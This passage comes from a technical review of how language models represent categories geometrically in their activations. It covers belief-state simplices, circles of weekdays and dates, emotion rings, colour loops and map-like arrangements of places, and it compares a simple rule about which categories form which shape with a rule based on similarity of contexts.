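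Text often produces activations between the days in the fixed plane of the circle, but rarely when they are compared with the other six days in the same sentence. Excerpts that end in a weekday also cannot show the effect of later words, as in "Tuesday night". In Llama, the circle shrinks to about a tenth of its size at the tokens after the weekday, so the circle seems an unlikely place to store that information.

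### Where a mixture of two days should lie

A point between Monday and Thursday could also represent uncertainty about which of the two is correct. A precise theory of where such a point should lie comes from a simpler setting, in which researchers know exactly what probability a model should assign to each possibility.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small models on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens must infer the probability of each hidden state, and the list of these probabilities is called a belief state. With three hidden states, the belief states lie in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state.

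One of their examples produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Before the observer has seen anything, the next token is equally likely to be any of the three, so the belief is at the centre of the triangle. If a 1 appears, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, because the random digit is a 1 only half the time. The next token is then the random digit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3, which puts the belief on an edge of the triangle. If a second 1 follows, it must be the random digit, so the next token is certainly 0 and the belief moves to a corner.

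In general, if η is the current belief as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state, the new belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens, the possible beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a model on the process's output and fitted a linear map with an offset, b = Wa + c, from the 64-dimensional final activation a to the correct belief b. The projected activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to only 20 per cent of the data also reproduced it on the remaining 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the activations, the projected points collapsed to the centre, so the regression alone had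 not produced the pattern. The projected activations fill much of the triangle's interior, and each point represents a particular mixture of the corners.

The linear map explains why a mixture lies on the chord, the straight line between two corners. Suppose a₁ maps to certainty about Monday and a₂ to certainty about Thursday. Their midpoint then maps to

W(a₁ + a₂)/2 + c = ½(Wa₁ + c) + ½(Wa₂ + c),

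which means even odds between the two days. Other activations could map to the same belief, but they would differ from the midpoint only in directions that the map ignores.

This kind of code needs a simplex to represent every mixture of weekdays. On a flat heptagon, the line from Monday to Thursday crosses the line from Tuesday to Friday, so the point where they cross would have to represent both a mixture of Monday and Thursday and a mixture of Tuesday and Friday. In a simplex, each point represents only one mixture.

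The theory also predicts where even odds between two days should appear in the two-dimensional picture of the week. Projection preserves midpoints, so even if the days form a simplex in six dimensions, even odds should appear halfway along the chord joining the two days on the heptagon. That point is closer to the centre than the corners are, by 10 per cent for neighbouring days, 38 per cent for days two apart and 78 per cent for days three apart. Its direction from the centre is halfway between the two days, so even odds between Monday and Wednesday should point towards Tuesday.

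Gupta and colleagues measured this by taking the layer-28 activation at the final full stop of each of 6,720 prompts, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The prompts covered every pair of days in both orders, with wording that ranged from "always" on one day and "never" on the other to "sometimes" on both.

For days two or three apart, the activations formed two clusters, one near the direction of each day named in the prompt. As the odds became more even, the clusters moved towards the centre but did not turn towards each other, so the activations followed neither the chord nor the arc. At even odds, the average radius was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than when the prompt gave one day as certain. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius. When the other day was more likely, most activations were near that day's direction, and they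 moved outward again as its odds grew. Five other sets of phrases, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. For neighbouring days, the clusters were too close together to separate clearly.

An uncertain activation therefore resembles a weaker version of the activation for one of the two days. This fits the cone that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2, where the distance from the centre grew with the intensity of the weekday feature. Centroids can mislead here because the average of two equal clusters lies halfway along the chord, where the theory puts a mixture, even if hardly any activations are there.

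This does not refute the theory of belief states. "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" can describe a flight that leaves on both days rather than uncertainty about one day, although that reading fits the percentages and odds less well. The measurement also covered only one plane in one layer, and a mixture could be visible elsewhere. In one of the small models Shai and colleagues trained, no single layer contained the full pattern of beliefs, but a linear map from all the layers together recovered it.

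It is less certain whether large language models have simplices with filled interiors. The small models had to track only three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues expect natural language to involve more states than a model has dimensions, so a large model would have to compress its beliefs. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activations fill a triangle or tetrahedron. For each of 13 candidates, Levinson tested whether a point's mixture of the corners predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five candidates passed, four of them on points from the interior. None of the three random groups passed. Levinson calls this preliminary evidence.

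Beliefs about a continuous quantity give a clearer example of activations filling the gaps between categories. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Llama 3.2 1B reads numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and its activations for different means form a smooth curve. The researchers trained linear probes to recognise means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. They could approximate the probe for 350 by interpolating between the probes for neighbouring means. They would not expect this to work for classes such as cats, dogs, horses and raccoons. The experiments covered only numbers.

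Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) reports a related test in models that process both images and text. As an image changed from yellow through orange to red, its activation moved along a straight line in the plane spanned by the yellow and red directions, so actual images produce the points between yellow and red.

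## Which categories have which shape

Most evidence so far comes from researchers who looked for one shape in one category. A good fit to a circle doesn't show that a line or a simplex would fit worse. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares how well several shapes fit the same activations.

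### Lines, circles and clusters compared

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling starts from labels. Each label is a number y, such as a date's position in the year on a scale from 0 to 1. Each candidate shape is a formula for the ideal distance d between two labels y and y′:

- Line: |y − y′|
- Logarithmic line: |log y − log y′|
- Semicircle: 2 sin(90° × |y − y′|)
- Circle: 2 sin(180° × |y − y′|)
- Clusters: 0 if the labels are equal and 1 if they differ

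The cluster formula describes a regular simplex with one corner for each value. (Tiblias and colleagues also tried a variant of the semicircle and one of the circle.) The method places points at the ideal distances, as far as three dimensions allow, and uses regression to find a linear map W from the activations to those points. It then calculates the stress on activations that the regression did not use:

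S = Σ (‖W(x − x′)‖ − d)² / Σ d², where the sums run over all pairs of activations x and x′.

A stress of zero is a perfect fit.

Each prompt describes what three people did and when, then ends with an unfinished sentence such as "The first person that took a bus was". The label is the date or time that goes with the correct answer, and the activation comes from the last token. The table shows the stress for Llama 3.2 3B, converted from the logarithms that Tiblias and colleagues report.

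| Label | Line | Logarithmic line | Semicircle | Circle | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.12 | **0.10** | 0.63 |
| Time of day | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.38 | **0.30** | 0.41 |
| Year of a historical event | 0.16 | 0.17 | **0.14** | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Length of time | 0.15 | **0.05** | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Frequency | 0.16 | **0.03** | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Season | 0.0018 | 0.0020 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | **0.0011** |

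The same shapes fit best in most of the other models, which included small ones from Google and Alibaba and a Llama with 70 billion parameters. The logarithmic line was clearly the best fit, but the lengths and frequencies in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically, so Tiblias and colleagues do not rule out an artefact. The evidence for the times-of-day circle is very weak, since shuffled labels gave a stress of 0.37. A much clearer circle appeared at the token for the time itself.

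A circle fitted dates best by only a small margin, but the result is more informative than the margin suggests because an open shape would suit the task better. To say who took the bus first, a model has to compare dates within one year, where 1 January and 31 December are as far apart as possible. The model also seems to use this part of its activations. Adding noise to a two-dimensional subspace at the date's own token lowered accuracy, while adding the same noise to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

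However, the fit doesn't show that dates fill the gaps between the months. If every date sat exactly at the middle of its month's arc, so that there were only twelve distinct points, the stress against the ideal circle would be about 0.01, far below the 0.10 measured for the real activations.

The comparison is also biased against the simplex. In three dimensions, at most four points can be equally distant from each other, so the cluster shape was bound to fit 365 dates badly even if the activations formed a perfect regular simplex. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the cluster shape's stress rises with the number of labels. A linear map can also send the corners of a simplex to any set of points, so values that form a simplex can fit any other shape too. The method can therefore rank curves against each other, but it can't determine whether values that best fit a circle are also the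 corners of a simplex.

### Seasons

The cluster shape gets a fair test with the seasons because there are only four of them. It fitted best when the prompt ended with words such as "The only person born in spring is", although every shape fitted almost perfectly. This is expected if the four points form a simplex, because a linear map can then turn them into any of the other shapes. If the seasons formed a flat square, no linear map could turn them into a tetrahedron, and the lowest possible stress would be about 0.029, more than 25 times the measured value. The four seasons therefore span three dimensions. The distances between them in the model remain unknown, because the regression stretches the points to fit the shape.

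The name of the season comes directly before the last token, and four different words are enough to produce four clusters. This is a simpler explanation for the change from a circle to clusters than Tiblias and colleagues' interpretation that the model reshapes its representation of dates to suit the question. In Llama 3.2 3B the fit was best in layer 2, probably before the model had computed who was born when. Qwen2.5 3B had even tighter clusters but picked the right person only 26 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing among three.

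Months are a harder case because they form both a cycle and a hierarchy, with three months in each season. A flat circle can't represent both in the way Park and colleagues require. Their rule says that December, January and February should have equal dot products with the direction from spring to winter, because being a particular winter month is subordinate to being in winter. On a flat circle, these dot products are in the ratio 1.37 : 1 : 0.37, because February is next to spring and December is not.

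Extra dimensions remove the conflict between representing the months as a cycle and grouping them into seasons. A dot product that picks out winter must be equally high for three neighbouring months and equally low for the other nine. The circle that the months go around once a year accounts for 55 per cent of the variance in that pattern, the circle that they go around twice accounts for 30 per cent, and faster waves account for the rest. In the Wikipedia counts of Storan and colleagues, the second circle was nearly half as large as the first, so the statistics of ordinary text could support seasons as well as a cycle. Neither Park and colleagues nor Tiblias and colleagues tested whether a model's months follow this rule.

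### Emotions

Emotions have no agreed order, but psychologists often place them on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). In James Russell's circumplex model (1980), emotions form a circle in the plane of these two scales. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for this circle in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) averaged the activations for texts that people had labelled with each of 27 emotions and subtracted the average for neutral texts. It also asked each model to rate the valence and arousal of the 27 emotion words. Regression on the principal components then gave two perpendicular directions that matched these ratings, with correlations of 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal in Llama. The emotions lay in a ring in the plane of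 these directions, with joy opposite sadness. The paper reports that a separate study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found that valence and arousal organise its emotion vectors.

The ring is loose. Sun and colleagues measure circularity as the average distance from the fitted centre divided by the standard deviation of that distance. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score 2.8. In one chosen layer per model, Llama scored 4.1, the smaller Qwen model 3.1, and the larger Qwen model 2.8, which is no better than the disc. An evenly filled ring would match Llama's score if its hole were about a third as wide as the whole ring.

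The fitting also limits what can be concluded from the ring. A regression with enough components can fit 27 points to almost any arrangement in a plane, so the ring may largely reproduce the model's own ratings. Sun and colleagues note that their directions match those ratings by construction, although the emotion vectors come from texts, not the words the model rated.

Valence has better support than arousal. The first principal component, which is computed without ratings, correlated with valence at up to 0.89, while no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. The fitted valence direction's ranking of 44,728 English words had a correlation of 0.71 with people's ranking, compared with 0.23 for arousal. Steering along the valence direction made the model's text steadily more pleasant or unpleasant. This evidence favours one long axis from unpleasant to pleasant, with arousal as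 a weaker second dimension, rather than a clean circle.

This is compatible with the finding that joy and sadness are perpendicular after whitening. Whitening shrinks the directions in which vectors vary most, and emotion vectors vary most along valence. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) shows that whitening can leave little similarity even between related concepts. It applies the method of Park and colleagues to mathematical concepts, but whitens activations instead of unembedding vectors. A concept and its parent then have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, compared with 0.02 for unrelated concepts. Finding that emotion vectors are perpendicular after whitening is therefore weak evidence against a common valence axis.

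Sun and colleagues kept only texts with a single emotion label, so their data cannot show where mixed feelings lie.

### Colours

Hues form a continuous circle, which languages divide into named colours. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) compared the arrangement of colour words in text-only models with the arrangement of colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements partly matched, and the match was closer in larger models.

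The match with CIELAB is weak in newer models. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) averaged each model's activations over the tokens of descriptions such as "dark green". They scored how closely the similarities between descriptions matched those between the colours in CIELAB, with 1 as a perfect match. For samples of 122 English descriptions, the scores of five text-only models peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 and fell to 0.08 to 0.17 by the final layer.

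In three of the five models, the peak came before the first layer, where each token's activation is still a fixed vector. At that stage "dark green" resembles "light green" because both contain *green*, so shared words could explain much of the match. They could also explain why descriptions with a basic colour term matched CIELAB three to four times better than descriptions without one, such as "dull teal". Loyola and colleagues attribute that difference to the colour categories that basic terms name.

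The clearest loop comes from images. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied three models that turn an image into a series of vectors and feed these to a language model. The centroids for 100 hues formed a closed loop, with intermediate hues filling the stretches between red, orange and yellow. The greens were bunched together. Similarity between hues fell with distance along the colour wheel up to about 90 degrees, then rose again, much like the ringing in Haiku's character counts.

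Savietto and colleagues think colour names may have warped the loop, but leave open whether the language model is responsible. Their colour wheel could also contribute, because it spaces hues by a screen's red, green and blue values, and people also see a wide range of it as green. A comparison with CIELAB would help separate the two explanations.

The colour vectors affect the models' output. In 60 photographs, the researchers removed the part of each image vector along one colour and added the same amount of another, for example to turn a red flower blue. The three models reported the new colour in 85 to 96 per cent of attempts. This tested jumps between six named colours, not movement around the loop. In a separate task, the models chose which of several colours was closest to a target. Similarity between colour vectors predicted their confidence (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84) better than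 distance on the colour wheel did (0.60 to 0.66).

### Places and other unordered lists

Like kinds of animal, cities have no natural order, but they do have locations. Tiblias and colleagues gave models prompts about where three people live and asked who lives closest to whom. They compared how well a flat map, a cylinder, a sphere and distances along the Earth's surface fit the activations. The sphere fit best in all three models, with a stress (a measure of misfit) of 0.10 in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.15 for the flat map.

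Modell took the probe that had found the curve of release years and applied it to 17,381 places in the United States. In layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the places lay on a bent sheet, and a single dot product could pick out many of the states. On a flat map, no dot product could pick out an interior state such as Kansas, because a dot product is always largest at the edge. The sheet has to bend so that such a state sticks out from its neighbours. The states can then be corners of a polytope and still keep their positions on the map.

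Other lists with no single natural order can be ordered on many scales at once. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used a survey in which Americans rated 360 words on 32 scales, such as soft to hard. For each scale, they averaged the differences between a model's activations for ten pairs of opposites, then ranked the 360 words along the resulting direction. The rankings correlated with people's ratings on every scale, from about 0.3 to above 0.8, in both Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B.

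The directions were chosen without using the ratings, so this is stronger evidence than a probe fitted to the ratings would be. With thousands of dimensions and only 360 words, such a probe could have reproduced any ratings.

A simplex is still a simplex when its corners fall in order along one direction. Every direction puts the corners in some order, and different directions can give different orders. For example, one direction can rank the corners of a triangle of *pillow*, *hammer* and *knife* by softness and another can rank them by danger, although none of the three lies between the other two in the triangle itself. The scales are still related. When Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a word along one scale, the model's judgement of it on other scales also changed, roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two scales' directions.

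### The categories side by side

Comparing categories across models assumes that different models arrange concepts in similar ways. Hu and colleagues provide some support for this by comparing the relations between words in 23 models, though they did not test whether any category forms a simplex or a circle. When a new prompt moved the activations for these words, the movements in one model helped predict the movements of other words in models from different companies. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less than isolated ones. Shapes found with different prompts are therefore less comparable than shapes found in different models with the same prompt.

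In the table, "not tested" means that the studies behind the row did not test that property.

| Category | Kind of order | Shape found | Model and layer | Points between values occupied? | Shape affects output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of animal | None, but a hierarchy | Simplex | Gemma-2B, final layer | Not tested | Not tested in generated text |
| Emotions | None, or two scales | Loose ring, longest along valence | Llama 3.1 8B, layers 5 and 31 | Not tested | Yes, along both scales |
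| Cities | Position on the globe | Sphere | Llama 3.2 3B, best layer | Not tested | Not tested |
| Places in the US | Position on a map | Bent sheet | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Weekdays | Cyclic | Seven clusters on a circle | Llama 3.1 8B, layers 2 and 28 | Rarely, within one context | Yes, at the seven days |
| Months | Cyclic, with seasons | Circle | Mistral 7B, layer 8 | By words for seasons | Yes, at the twelve months |
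| Dates | Cyclic | Circle | Llama 3.2 3B, layer 6 | Unclear | Noise at the date lowers accuracy |
| Seasons in a question | Cyclic | Simplex | Llama 3.2 3B, layer 2 | Not tested | Noise at the date lowers accuracy |
| Hues in images | Cyclic | Uneven loop | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, image vectors | Yes | Yes, for six named colours |
| Numbers from 0 to 99 | Ordinal | Helix | GPT-J, several layers | Not tested | Yes |
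| Character counts | Ordinal | Twisting curve | Claude 3.5 Haiku, layer 2 | Not tested | Yes |
| Release years | Ordinal | Bent curve | Llama 2 7B, up to layer 16 | Not tested | Yes, in earlier layers |
| Lengths of time | Ordinal | Logarithmic line | Llama 3.2 3B, best layer | Not tested | Not tested |
| Size of a number | Ordinal | No clear progression | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Not tested | Not tested |

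### Testing the simple rule

The simple rule says that categories without an order form a simplex and categories with an order form a curve.

The rule's claim about simplices is hard to refute, because almost any small set of points in thousands of dimensions forms a simplex. The seasons form one despite their order, and the weekdays probably do too. The rule would be more informative if it predicted a regular simplex for unordered categories, but none of the studies in the table has shown one in coordinates chosen independently of the category. The emotions and the places also show that an unordered category can have a few dimensions that matter much more than the rest.

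The claim about curves has exceptions, such as the sizes of numbers in Gemma. Categories can also form other shapes without having a linear or cyclic order. For example, cities form a sphere, as do stars, and unrelated words formed a sheet in Llama after it read a random walk across a grid. Even when ordered values follow a curve, they may be only separate points along it, as the weekdays are.

A rule based on similarity fits the table better: *values that appear in similar contexts lie close together, and the main pattern in those similarities determines the largest dimensions of the shape.* Ordered values often form a curve because neighbouring values tend to appear in similar contexts. Map positions form a sheet for the same reason, and values that are all equally similar to each other form a regular simplex. The smaller dimensions can make the same points a simplex, whatever shape the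 largest ones show. Whether anything lies between the values depends instead on the inputs. For example, images contain every shade between yellow and red, but text rarely refers to anything between Monday and Tuesday.

This rule has exceptions too:

- **Calculation.** Numbers lie on circles that suit addition in base ten, and networks trained on modular addition form circles even without correlations in the data.
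- **Tokens.** Gemma reads numbers digit by digit, which may be why their sizes form no curve.
- **Prompts.** A question about seasons can produce four clusters where a question about dates produces a circle, and a long enough prompt can give unrelated words a new arrangement.

The two rules make different predictions for a category such as the planets. The planets' order from the Sun suggests a curve from Mercury to Neptune. The rule based on similarity predicts that curve only if writers mention neighbouring planets in similar contexts. If writers mostly contrast the small rocky planets with the giant ones, the largest dimension should separate those two groups, and the order within each group should matter much less.
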